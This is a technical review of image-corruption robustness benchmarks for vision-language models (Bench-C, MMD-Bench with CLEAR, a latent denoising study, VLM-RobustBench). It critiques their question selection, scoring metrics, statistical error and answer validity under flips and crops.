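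The tests with two corruptions at once also fill a gap that R-Bench left. They use ImageNet10-C, a set of corrupted images to classify, and the order of the corruptions matters a great deal. With ordinary decoding, LLaVA-1.5 scores 49.5% on images labelled noise plus blur and 25.1% on those labelled blur plus noise. If the labels give the order in which the corruptions were applied, the first score is probably higher because blurring second smooths away much of the noise. The lower score would then be for the more realistic order, since in a camera the lens or movement blurs the image before the sensor adds noise.

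## Bench-C and MMD-Bench: which questions to corrupt

Corrupting a picture leaves most of a model's answers unchanged. A model that can tell that a bus is red can usually still do so through fog, and it still misses most of the questions it missed on the clean picture. Sui and colleagues argue that such questions are weak evidence about robustness because they hardly separate one model from another, so they built Bench-C from questions whose answers change as the picture gets worse. Hao and colleagues instead corrupted every picture in six existing tests to make MMD-Bench, which they introduced in April 2026 together with CLEAR, their method for answering questions about damaged pictures.

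### Choosing 849 questions out of 4,000

Bench-C starts from a pool of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, which Sui and colleagues drew from six tests covering charts and maps, spatial puzzles, street scenes and general knowledge. Three small models (Moondream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) answered every question under 19 corruption types at five severity levels. For each question, model and corruption type this gives five answers. If the question has $K$ options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$, the variation is

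$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Big).$$

$G$ is 0 when all five answers are the same. On a question with four options, three answers of A and two of B give a $G$ of 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16), or 0.64. A question's responsiveness is the mean of $G$ over all corruption types and all three models.

A question stays in only if each of the three models changed its answer between severity levels at least once, which leaves 1,750 questions. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers add a second score, which is higher for questions whose picture and wording differ from those already chosen. They keep every question whose combined score is above the average. This leaves 849 questions, or 21% of the pool, which make 80,655 pairs of a question and a corrupted picture. The selection raises the share of questions about web pages, maps and charts and lowers the share about driving scenes.

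The selection doesn't depend heavily on any one of the small models. When Sui and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without one of them, they selected between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions again. None of the three small models is among the 13 tested, whereas the small captioners used to pick MMCBench's hard images also appear in its ranking.

The filter fits the stated aim less well. If one small model's answer to a question never changes and the other two models' answers do, the question separates the models, but the filter discards it. It keeps only questions on which all three models change their answers. These questions may still separate larger models, whose accuracy drops on Bench-C range from 4.0 to 11.5 points, but scores on the full pool would be needed to tell whether the selection widened that range.

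The selection doesn't use the answer to the clean picture either. A model that answers the clean picture correctly but gives the same wrong answer at every corruption level has a variation of 0, whereas a model that can't answer the question even on the clean picture and picks a different option each time has a high variation. Sui and colleagues say that a question answered wrongly at every level has no variation, but this is true only if the wrong answer is always the same.

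### How selection enlarges a drop

Suppose a test has 100 questions and corruption affects the answers to only 20 of them. Two invented models take it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 unaffected questions | 60 | 40 |
| Right on the other 20, clean | 12 | 12 |
| Right on the other 20, corrupted | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy drop, all 100 questions | 6 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy drop, the 20 alone | 30 points | 25 points |
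| Relative drop, all 100 questions | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Relative drop, the 20 alone | 50% | 42% |

Removing the 80 unaffected questions multiplies each accuracy drop by five, although neither model has changed. In general, if a suite keeps a share $s$ of the questions and the discarded ones lose nothing,

$$\text{drop on selected questions}=\frac{\text{drop on all questions}}{s}.$$

Every model's accuracy drop grows by the same factor, so ranking the models by that drop gives the same order. Ranking them by relative drop can reverse the order. Model B looks more fragile than model A on the full test but less fragile on the selection, because the unaffected questions had raised A's clean accuracy more than B's.

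The 13 models on Bench-C lose 7.2 points on average. If they lost nothing on the discarded 79% of the pool, the average drop on all 4,000 questions would be 1.5 points, and if they lost as much there as on the retained questions, it would be 7.2. The true figure is probably in between, since 901 of the discarded questions passed the responsiveness filter and only missed the final cut.

Sui and colleagues themselves warn that Bench-C is no estimate of how often models fail in natural use. It suits a researcher who wants to compare models, or to learn which kinds of damage unsettle them, without paying for thousands of answers that rarely change. Anyone who wants to know how many extra errors to expect from a bad camera needs unselected questions, preferably from the job the camera will do. Selecting corruptions can inflate a drop in the same way, which matters for OCR-Robust, the suite that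 Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) present in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*

### The Robustness Alignment Score

A model assigns a probability to each answer option, but accuracy measures only whether the most probable option is correct. The probability of the correct option can fall from 90% to 50% without reducing accuracy, even though a little more blur might now change the model's answer. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is meant to measure such changes.

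It has two ingredients. One is the gap between confidence and correctness. If $p$ is the list of option probabilities,

$$C=\begin{cases}1-\max p & \text{if the top option is right}\\ \max p & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

so $C$ is small for a confident right answer and for a hesitant wrong one. The other is the entropy $S$, scaled to run from 0 (all probability on one option) to 1 (equal probability on every option). Writing $\Delta$ for the corrupted value minus the clean value, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

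$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+.$$

The first term does most of the work. The second is an extra penalty for a model that becomes both worse matched to the truth and more certain. The third reduces the reward when the match improves but the model becomes less certain. These invented cases have four options, with the leftover probability split equally:

| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | RAS |
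|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 90% sure | right, 50% sure | +0.40 | +0.58 | −0.40 |
| right, 50% sure | wrong, 90% sure | +0.40 | −0.58 | −0.63 |
| wrong, 90% sure | right, 50% sure | −0.40 | +0.58 | +0.17 |
| right, 35% sure | wrong, 35% sure | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

The last row shows a weakness. The model has lost a right answer, yet it gets a better score than the model in the third row, which has gained one. This follows from the definition: when a right answer held with confidence $p$ gives way to a wrong one held with confidence $p'$, $\Delta C$ equals $p+p'-1$, so the score is positive whenever the two confidences add up to less than 1. Such cases can't be typical of Bench-C, because the average score over all lost answers is strongly negative:

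| Clean → corrupted | Share of all pairs | Mean RAS | Contribution to overall RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

The average drop of 7.2 points combines 12.0 points lost with 4.8 points gained. Corruption overturned 23% of the answers that had been right, although the relative drop is 14%. Any suite that keeps its models' answers could count lost and gained answers separately, because the count doesn't require probabilities.

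Changes that don't affect accuracy, shown in the first and last rows, make up about a fifth of the overall RAS. On average, an answer that stays correct after corruption loses very little support.

RAS also changes the ranking less than Sui and colleagues suggest. They point out that Qwen2.5-VL ranks first in accuracy on corrupted pictures and last in RAS, but it also ranks last in plain accuracy drop. For all 13 models, the ranks by RAS and by accuracy drop are within two places of each other. The table shows six of the models, and its last column assumes that guessing scores 25%.

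| Model | Clean | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | RAS | Lost above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 | 17% | −0.118 | 28% |
| SAIL-VL 1.6 | 58.0% | 6.3 | 11% | −0.073 | 19% |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | 9.4 | 17% | −0.101 | 30% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 4.9 | 11% | −0.049 | 23% |
| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 4.0 | 9% | −0.058 | 21% |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 4.1 | 12% | −0.057 | 40% |

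Emu3-Chat has the second-best RAS and the second-smallest accuracy drop, but its accuracy on clean images is only a little above chance, and corruption removes two fifths of that margin. Neither RAS nor the accuracy drop corrects for a low starting accuracy.

As severity rises, answers that were right on the clean picture lose more support, and blur harms them most. Answers that were wrong appear to improve, which Sui and colleagues interpret as instability instead of real correction. The improvement is partly a result of the scoring, because a wrong answer has no correctness to lose and any loss of confidence in it raises $C$. Sorting the questions by their clean result therefore pushes the two groups' scores in opposite directions even if corruption only makes the model guess.

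The score needs the probability of every option, so the main comparison uses 13 models that expose these probabilities. Commercial services often return only the answer. For these, Sui and colleagues ask the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count how often each option comes up. In a check on Qwen3-VL-Plus, with 100 questions and one corruption type, counting gave a RAS of −0.036 and the real probabilities gave −0.037. For GPT-4o, counting gave −0.106 on 100 questions under all 19 types, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. Asking each of the 80,655 corrupted questions just ten times takes more than 800,000 requests, and the counts depend on how much randomness the user allows.

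### MMD-Bench: six tests corrupted whole

MMD-Bench needs only ordinary answers. Its 16 corruptions fall into four groups:

- capture: lens blur, lens flare, motion blur, a dirty lens, altered saturation
- transmission: JPEG compression, swapped blocks, shifted mean, scan lines
- environment: darkness, air turbulence, Gaussian noise, colour diffusion
- later editing: sharpness changes, graffiti, watermarks

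Each comes in three strengths. Hao and colleagues adjusted the settings until "low" was noticeable but harmless to the content, "mid" began to impair fine recognition and "hard" hid many details for good. They print scores at all three strengths only for CLEAR-RL, the final version of their own model:

| Test | Questions | What it covers | Clean | Low | Mid | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 2,974 | 20 kinds of perception and reasoning | 80.0 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 72.5 |
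| MM-Vet | 218 | open questions that combine several skills | 61.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| MMVP | 300 | pictures that CLIP confuses and people don't | 77.0 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | counting, depth and position | 76.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | questions that need the picture | 65.9 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | driving and everyday scenes | 61.4 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.1 |
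| Average | | | 70.3 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 65.0 |

Nearly two thirds of the loss comes between mid and hard. The RealWorldQA score hardly changes, which Hao and colleagues attribute to questions about scene layout, where fine texture matters little. Bench-C would mostly discard these stable questions. MMD-Bench keeps them, so it better shows how corruption affects an ordinary test score, but it is worse at telling models apart because so much of the score can't change.

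The average gives all six tests equal weight, so one MM-Vet question counts as much as nearly 14 from MMBench.

Each picture probably received only one corruption at each strength, although the paper says that it received all 16 and that the score is the average. All nine hard scores on MMVP correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 300, and all nine on MMStar to a whole number out of 1,500. An average over 16 versions would do that only about one time in 16. If each picture did receive a single corruption, the scores for individual corruptions rest on only about 19 questions from MMVP and 14 from MM-Vet. On these scores, BAGEL, the model that CLEAR starts from, gets 56.4% under hard motion blur and 62.3% under hard sharpness changes.

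### How much of the loss CLEAR recovers

CLEAR-RL rebuilds 5% of pictures before answering at low corruption strength and 36% at hard. It uses the rebuilt version in its reasoning in the compressed form that BAGEL uses to generate images, without first turning it into a visible picture. CLEAR-SFT is the version before the last stage of training, which rewards correct answers.

| Average of six tests | Clean | Hard | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop |
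|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 66.9% | 59.6% | 7.3 | 10.9% |
| CLEAR-SFT | 69.3% | 63.0% | 6.3 | 9.1% |
| CLEAR-RL | 70.3% | 65.0% | 5.3 | 7.6% |

On hard pictures, CLEAR-RL scores 5.4 points more than BAGEL, which is 74% of BAGEL's drop from clean pictures. But CLEAR-RL also scores 3.4 points more on clean pictures, so its own drop is only 2.0 points, or 27%, smaller. The paper's text gives this as 24%, based on a drop that doesn't match its table. A BAGEL user who switched would gain the full 5.4 points on hard pictures, but the 2.0 points are a better measure of added robustness. Chance could account for a fair part of those 2.0 points, because the average includes tests as small as MM-Vet and MMVP.

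A more direct experiment supports the idea behind CLEAR. Hao and colleagues ran all the model's steps but replaced the rebuilt picture with the damaged one in the same compressed form. The hard score fell from 65.0% to 62.1%, so the rebuilt pictures seem to help, although the score may also have fallen because the model had not learned to expect such input at that step.

The larger problem is that CLEAR was trained on about 48,000 questions whose pictures carried the same 16 corruptions, at the same three strengths, as the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers using ImageNet-C to avoid this. BAGEL had no such training. The component tests also lack a version of BAGEL trained on the same questions with clean pictures, a comparison that would show how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone.

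CLEAR-RL beats BAGEL on R-Bench, which other researchers built, but swapped blocks, shifted mean and colour diffusion appear both in R-Bench and in CLEAR's own list of corruptions. Without clean scores for the same questions, we also can't tell whether CLEAR-RL is more robust or just a better model in general.

### A test for latent denoising

In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also built a corruption test to evaluate their own remedy, but they avoided two of these problems. Their method never trains on corrupted pictures. Instead, it mixes noise into about 10% of the image tokens inside the model, blanks out another 2%, and trains the model to recover the vision encoder's original output at those positions. The extra parts are switched off after training. Each model also has a counterpart trained the same way but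 without the denoising.

The test applies four families of damage (noise, blur, weather and digital) at levels 3 and 5 to the pictures of 11 benchmarks. Within a family, a fixed calculation assigns each picture one type of damage, so both twins get exactly the same pictures. Averaging the ten benchmarks scored in per cent over the four families at level 5 gives these results:

| Model | Clean, ordinary twin | Clean, denoising | Drop, ordinary twin (points) | Drop, denoising (points) |
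|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 52.5% | 53.4% | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP | 52.8% | 55.2% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 75.9% | 77.7% | 19.9 | 18.8 |

The denoising version scores higher in every family on every benchmark but, as with CLEAR, much of that lead also appears on clean pictures. The drop under corruption shrinks by almost a quarter for the first model, but by only about 3% for the second and 6% for the third. Parikh and colleagues emphasise cases such as MMStar under noise, where the method reduces the first model's drop from 4.2 points to 1.5. On TextVQA under blur, however, Qwen2.5-VL's drop only goes from 47.9 points to 47.8.

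Among the ordinary twins, Qwen2.5-VL falls from 82.2% to 58.8% on VQAv2 under level 5 noise, while LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP falls only from 76.7% to 69.4% and ends up ahead. Resizing may be part of the reason, because this LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels a side, while Qwen2.5-VL normally keeps more of the original pixels and their noise.

Both groups chose the corruptions, strengths and benchmarks knowing what their method was supposed to repair. This affects the reported gains more than the drops of the unmodified models. BAGEL's 7.3-point drop does not depend on CLEAR's training, though it does depend on a list of corruptions that suited the project. The gains are best treated as upper estimates until someone without a stake in the method measures them on other corruptions. Swapping the two groups' tests would be an easy first step, since CLEAR never trained on snow, frost or fog,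 and the denoising models have not been exposed to graffiti or a dirty lens.

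## VLM-RobustBench: 133 settings and the largest drops

Rohit Saxena, Alessandro Suglia and Pasquale Minervini built *VLM-RobustBench* with 49 kinds of damage, more than any suite described so far, and applied them to ordinary questions without selecting for fragile ones. They focus on the largest drops. Their models lose about 2.5 points on average on MMBench, but a few kinds of damage lower scores by 10, 20 or even 34 points. They conclude that models cope well with noise and compression but badly with changes that move or resample pixels. However, some of the largest losses may occur because the damage removed the answer from the picture or changed which answer is right.

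### Forty-nine kinds of damage

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass, zoom |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt and pepper |
| Weather | fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Geometric | rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic |
| Occlusion | blocked centre, random block, grid mask |
| Colour and tone | brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma (each up and down), hue shift, colour jitter |
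| Resolution | downsample, upsample, sharpen, posterise, solarise |
| Added elements | text overlay, watermark, border |
| On-off | grayscale, inverted colours, equalise, autocontrast, swapped colour channels, horizontal flip, vertical flip |

The 42 types in the first nine rows each come at low, mid and high strength, which makes 126 settings. The seven on-off transforms bring the total to 133. Fixed random seeds give every model the same damaged version of each picture.

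The questions come from two multiple-choice tests. MMBench mostly covers everyday perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with ten options each. To keep the evaluation manageable, Saxena and colleagues took a 20% sample of each, balanced across categories, which gave them 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

The printed results don't fit those totals. The MMBench losses that the paper gives to two decimals for Gemma 3 all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 853. On MMMU-Pro, all nine clean scores in the main table correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 324, and five of them are impossible with 532 questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters for MMBench, but a sample of 324 would make every MMMU-Pro score noticeably less certain.

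The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from nine models that answer with a single letter. The other two are "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The ICML 2026 version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and its abstract gives the same headline figures. The preprint's per-model figures are all for models far smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

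### What the picture adds to the score

Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without the pictures. From this no-image baseline, $A_{\text{none}}$, they define

$$\text{Visual Gain}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{none}}$$

and divide the accuracy drop by it:

$$\text{Relative Corruption Error}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}}}{\text{Visual Gain}}\times 100\%.$$

At 0%, the damage to the picture has not lowered the model's performance. At 100%, the model does no better than it would without a picture, and above 100%, it does worse with the damaged picture than with none.

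Here is how this works for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.2% | 35.2% |
| No-image baseline | 42.0% | 23.8% |
| Visual Gain (points) | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Largest accuracy drop (points) | 30.2 | 9.0 |
| Relative drop | 33% | 25% |
| Relative Corruption Error | 63% | 78% |

The worst corruption lowers accuracy more on MMBench than on MMMU-Pro, in both absolute and relative terms. Its Relative Corruption Error is higher on MMMU-Pro, however, because the images there add little accuracy and the corruption removes most of that gain.

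The same contrast holds for all nine models. Visual Gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a typical model that lost all use of the picture would fall by about 12 points on MMMU-Pro. Pictures help these models less on MMMU-Pro, partly because many of its questions are too hard for them even with an uncorrupted picture. The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro therefore don't show that the models' vision is more robust there.

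This improves on the scores in earlier suites, which often don't show how far a model could have fallen. However, it is less reliable when Visual Gain, its denominator, is small. Qwen3-VL-4B has a Visual Gain of only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, or 23 questions out of 324. The strongest elastic warping and the strongest "upsample" setting each lower its accuracy by 7.4 points, or 24 questions, giving a Relative Corruption Error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues describe the two corruptions as "truly adversarial" in this case, but if the model had lost one fewer question, the error would be exactly 100%.

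The Visual Gain of 7.1 points is an estimate. If withholding the pictures switched a fifth of the model's answers between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the true gain could easily be 5 or 10 points.

Qwen3-VL-4B also has a negative average on MMMU-Pro, −6.8% over the 133 settings, so it did slightly better on damaged pictures than on clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model barely relies on the pictures. The gain is about 0.5 points, or one to two questions. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so if the model happened to miss two questions on the clean pictures that it usually gets right, nearly every corruption would seem to help. The low Visual Gain is much better evidence for their conclusion than the negative average.

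VLM-RobustBench also reports mean corruption error, the ImageNet-C score, on MMBench with Gemma 3 as the reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9%. But its error rate on clean images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the score adds almost no information about how much corruption hurts the model. The other models' scores are also within about 7 points of what you would predict from their clean error rates alone.

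### The largest losses

These are accuracy drops on MMBench in points, averaged within each family:

| Damage | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsample, high | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Solarise, high | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Pixelation, high | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
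| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur, low | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

The largest drop is 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under "upsample". Strong JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20, lowers Qwen3-VL's score by 0.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.6. It changes about 1% of the Molmo2 family's answers from right to wrong and 4.3% of Gemma 3's, so their scores can fall by at most about 1 point and 4.3 points, respectively.

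Even at low severity, glass blur lowers scores by about 8 points on average, more than most other corruptions do at full strength. It is the most or second most harmful low-severity setting for each of the nine models. In the older MMRobustness suite, by contrast, glass blur was among the mildest corruptions.

Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 lose more than twice as much to strong shot noise as the other two families do, and about as much as they lose to zoom blur. For choosing a model for dim photographs, the shot noise row is more useful than the top two.

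Model size explains little of this. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B each have severe failures, defined as losing more than a tenth of clean accuracy, in 3.8% of settings. The preprint also fits a line through each family's average drops and model sizes. But each family has only two or three models, and a line through two points always fits perfectly, as Molmo2's does, so these fits mean very little.

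### What does "upsample" do?

The parameter list describes "upsample" only by a scale of 1.5, 3 or 6 and the word "interpolation". Taken literally, this description means that the picture gets larger and keeps all its content. In line with this, the lay summary of the ICML version includes resizing among the mild changes that reduce accuracy.

Gemma 3 loses 32 points, which makes that reading hard to believe. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its vision encoder takes square images resized to 896×896 pixels. If software enlarges a picture sixfold and Gemma then shrinks it to 896×896, the encoder should receive almost the same picture as before. Gemma has an optional mode that divides large images into windows and resizes each one separately, but the windows together cover the whole image, so no part of it is lost.

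The software may first shrink the picture and then enlarge it, which would destroy fine detail. The suite's "downsample" corruption helps test this explanation. Its high setting uses a scale of 0.15, slightly harsher than one sixth, and lowers the four families' scores by 5 to 10 points. Lost detail therefore accounts for at most a third of the damage.

Cropping fits the numbers better. If the software enlarges the picture and then cuts out a piece of the original size, this is what remains:

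| Scale | Share of the picture left after cropping | Drop on MMBench, by family (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 2–4 |
| 3 | 11% | 13–18 |
| 6 | 3% | 29–33 |

A model or a person shown only 3% of a photograph often can't know the answer. Cropping would also explain why the losses are so similar across four model families that react very differently to noise and pixelation. The paper doesn't mention a crop, and only the code, which Saxena and colleagues promise to release, could show whether there was one.

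"Upsample" is the suite's leading example of spatial fragility. The preprint counts a drop of more than 10 points as catastrophic and attributes 38 of the 58 such cases on MMBench (65.5%) to spatial and resampling damage. "Upsample" accounts for 18 of those 38, two for each model. Without it, the share falls to 50%.

Elastic warping would then have the largest drops, at 23 to 29 points at high strength. Its description is also incomplete, because the parameter list gives the strength (30, 80 and 180) but not the amount of smoothing. Software for elastic warping usually draws a random displacement for every pixel, smooths those displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies them by the strength. A lot of smoothing distorts the picture gently, whereas very little scatters neighbouring pixels and may make the picture unreadable.

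At low strength, elastic warping lowers the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by only 0.8 points. In its introduction, VLM-RobustBench attributes losses of up to 34 points to resampling or "mild geometric distortion", but those losses all occur at the highest strength setting.

### When the right answer changes

Suppose the question is which animal is on the left, and the answer is the cat. A horizontal flip puts the dog on the left, but the suite still marks "cat" as correct. A model that describes the flipped picture accurately therefore loses a point, while one that answers without using the picture may still get it.

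Flips and inverted colours have some of the most striking results in the suite:

| On-off transform | Drop on MMBench (points) | Drop on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Equalise | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Grayscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Autocontrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Saxena and colleagues call these transforms trivial and note that a vertical flip does more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at full strength. They infer that models have strong expectations about which way up things are, and some of the loss surely comes from that. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) studied basic changes such as an object's size, position and orientation, and found that models cope with some orientations but remain fragile to others.

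But a vertical flip also swaps "above" and "below", and either flip turns printed words into mirror writing. Inverted colours make a white shirt black. The drop from the horizontal flip is the most suspicious, since a mirrored street or kitchen looks natural. That 6.9-point drop probably comes largely from questions about left and right and from text that has become hard to read. The paper doesn't break these drops down by type of question, so readers can't tell how much of each is model error and how much is correct answers marked wrong.

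One could repair the test fairly easily by leaving out questions about position when flipping images and questions about colour when inverting them, or by rewriting the answers to match the altered images.

The problem extends to some of the graded corruptions. The high setting for saturation uses a factor of 0, which removes all colour and so repeats the grayscale transform. The hue shift goes up to 90 degrees, enough to turn red things greenish. Solarising inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold, which the low setting puts at 200 on a scale that ends at 255, so white pages, bright skies and snow all turn nearly black. This is a large change to a chart, which ends up on a black background with its colours partly inverted, yet the paper cites the 5.6-point drop from low solarising as a case of a mild change doing surprising harm.

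On MMBench, questions about the style of a picture lose the most, with an average drop of 5.3 points over all settings. Part of that drop may arise because posterising a photograph or removing its colour changes its style, but answers are still marked against the original style.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding flips and elastic warping to training images. If developers flipped images without correcting the answers about left and right, they would train models on wrong answers.

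### Answer flips and sampling error

As with Bench-C, the accuracy drop is the share of answers that change from right to wrong under corruption, $F_+$, minus the share that change from wrong to right, $F_-$. On MMBench, strong "upsample" makes 36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers wrong, compared with 33% for strong elastic warping and 1.6% for strong JPEG compression.

The two shares also show how far chance could move a drop. Each question contributes +1 if the model loses the answer, −1 if it gains one, and 0 if nothing changes. For $n$ questions the standard error of the drop is

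$$\sqrt{\frac{F_++F_--(F_+-F_-)^2}{n}}.$$

On MMBench at low strength, models lose 1.79% of answers and gain 1.05%. With 853 questions that gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The paper's averages for the other levels give the following, with $n$ set to the 324 questions that fit the MMMU-Pro results:

| | Lost | Gained | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
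| MMBench, mid | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| MMBench, high | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

With 532 questions, the low-level error on MMMU-Pro would be 0.9 points. These errors apply to one model under one typical corruption. Averaging over nine models reduces them, but by less than nine separate samples would, because all the models answer the same questions.

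For a single model, a drop at low strength has to reach about 1.2 points on MMBench, or more than 2 on MMMU-Pro, to be clearly distinguishable from zero. The drops of 8 points for glass blur and 30 for "upsample" are far above these thresholds, but those for most of the 133 settings are not. At low strength on MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption lowered the score by a point or less.

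According to the paper's summary of flips, the seven on-off transforms together overturn 12.3% of answers on MMBench, over six times the rate for low-level damage. The 12.3% figure seems to be wrong, because the transforms' separate rates average 6.8%.

### Do stronger settings do more harm?

ImageNet-C is based on the assumption that each step up in severity makes a picture harder. Saxena and colleagues tested this by counting reversals, where a model's score drops more at low severity than at mid, or more at mid than at high. They found reversals in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, and concluded that severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty. They argued that the reversals can't be due to sampling, because the corruptions are the same on every run.

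Fixed seeds guarantee that a repeat run on the same questions would give the same result, but a different sample of questions could still give a different one. That sampling uncertainty is what matters to anyone who wants to generalize beyond the questions tested.

Chance alone would produce many reversals. If a corruption does no real harm at any strength, its three measured drops differ only by accident. The drops increase with strength in only one of their six possible orders, so the corruption would count as reversed five times out of six. If the low and mid settings are harmless and the high one clearly hurts, chance decides only the order of the first two drops, and half of such cases would count as reversed.

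The paper's counts make a rough estimate possible. There are 378 cases for each test (nine models times 42 corruptions). Treating a drop of a point or less as harmless, and assuming that a corruption harmless at one strength is also harmless at weaker ones, gives this:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless even at high | 94 | 188 |
| Harmless at mid but not at high | 88 | 42 |
| Reversals expected by chance | about 122 (32%) | about 178 (47%) |
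| Reversals reported | 114 (30%) | 212 (56%) |

Chance could account for all the reversals on MMBench and more than four fifths of those on MMMU-Pro. This estimate is a little high because ties don't count as reversals and some drops below a point are real and correctly ordered. But it also misses reversals that chance can cause among drops of 2 or 3 points, particularly on MMMU-Pro, where the errors are larger. Either way, the number of reversals alone is poor evidence that stronger damage doesn't make the tests harder. The average drop rises with each step in severity on both tests, from 0.7 to 1.9 to 4.6 points on MMBench and from 0.4 to 0.9 to 1.7 on MMMU-Pro.

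Glass blur is the exception. It lowers scores less as its strength increases, and chance doesn't explain the pattern. Averaged over the models, the drop on MMBench is about 8 points at low strength, 7 at mid and 6 at high. Gemma 3's drop shrinks from 10.7 to 8.2 to 5.5 points. The average drops for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families also shrink steadily, and the average drop on MMMU-Pro follows the same order.

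The reversal may come from how the severity levels were set. Glass blur normally swaps pixels with near neighbours, which makes edges ragged, and also smooths the picture. The parameter list gives only the smoothing widths, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. If the swapping stays the same at all three levels, the extra smoothing would soften the ragged edges, and the "high" picture could be easier for a model to interpret. The reversal would then result from the choice of parameters and would not be evidence about whether models find worse pictures harder.

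VLM-RobustBench also claims that a low level of one corruption can hurt more than a high level of another. This is true of the settings tested, where low-level glass blur lowers scores by 8 points and high-level darkening lowers them by 1.6. But Saxena and colleagues set the levels separately for each corruption, so "low" and "high" aren't comparable across corruptions. They also didn't ask people to rate how damaged the pictures look or to answer the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that models and people disagree about what makes a picture hard.

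### Patches or lost detail

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that spatial damage hurts performance so much because it gives the vision encoder image patches unlike those it learned from. Glass blur and elastic warping rearrange the pixels inside a patch or push them over its border, and resizing leaves interpolation artifacts. Darkening, noise and compression leave each pixel where it was, so in their account the encoder can still interpret the arrangement.

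Glass blur fits this explanation well, since it rearranges pixels locally in that way. Other results fit less well. Inverting the colours moves no pixels but lowers the score by 10 points, and strong shot noise lowers Gemma 3's score by nearly 13. Rotation, shear and perspective changes do move content across patch borders, but on MMBench they aren't among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models at any strength. A general weakness to moved pixels therefore doesn't explain the drops from "upsample" and elastic warping.

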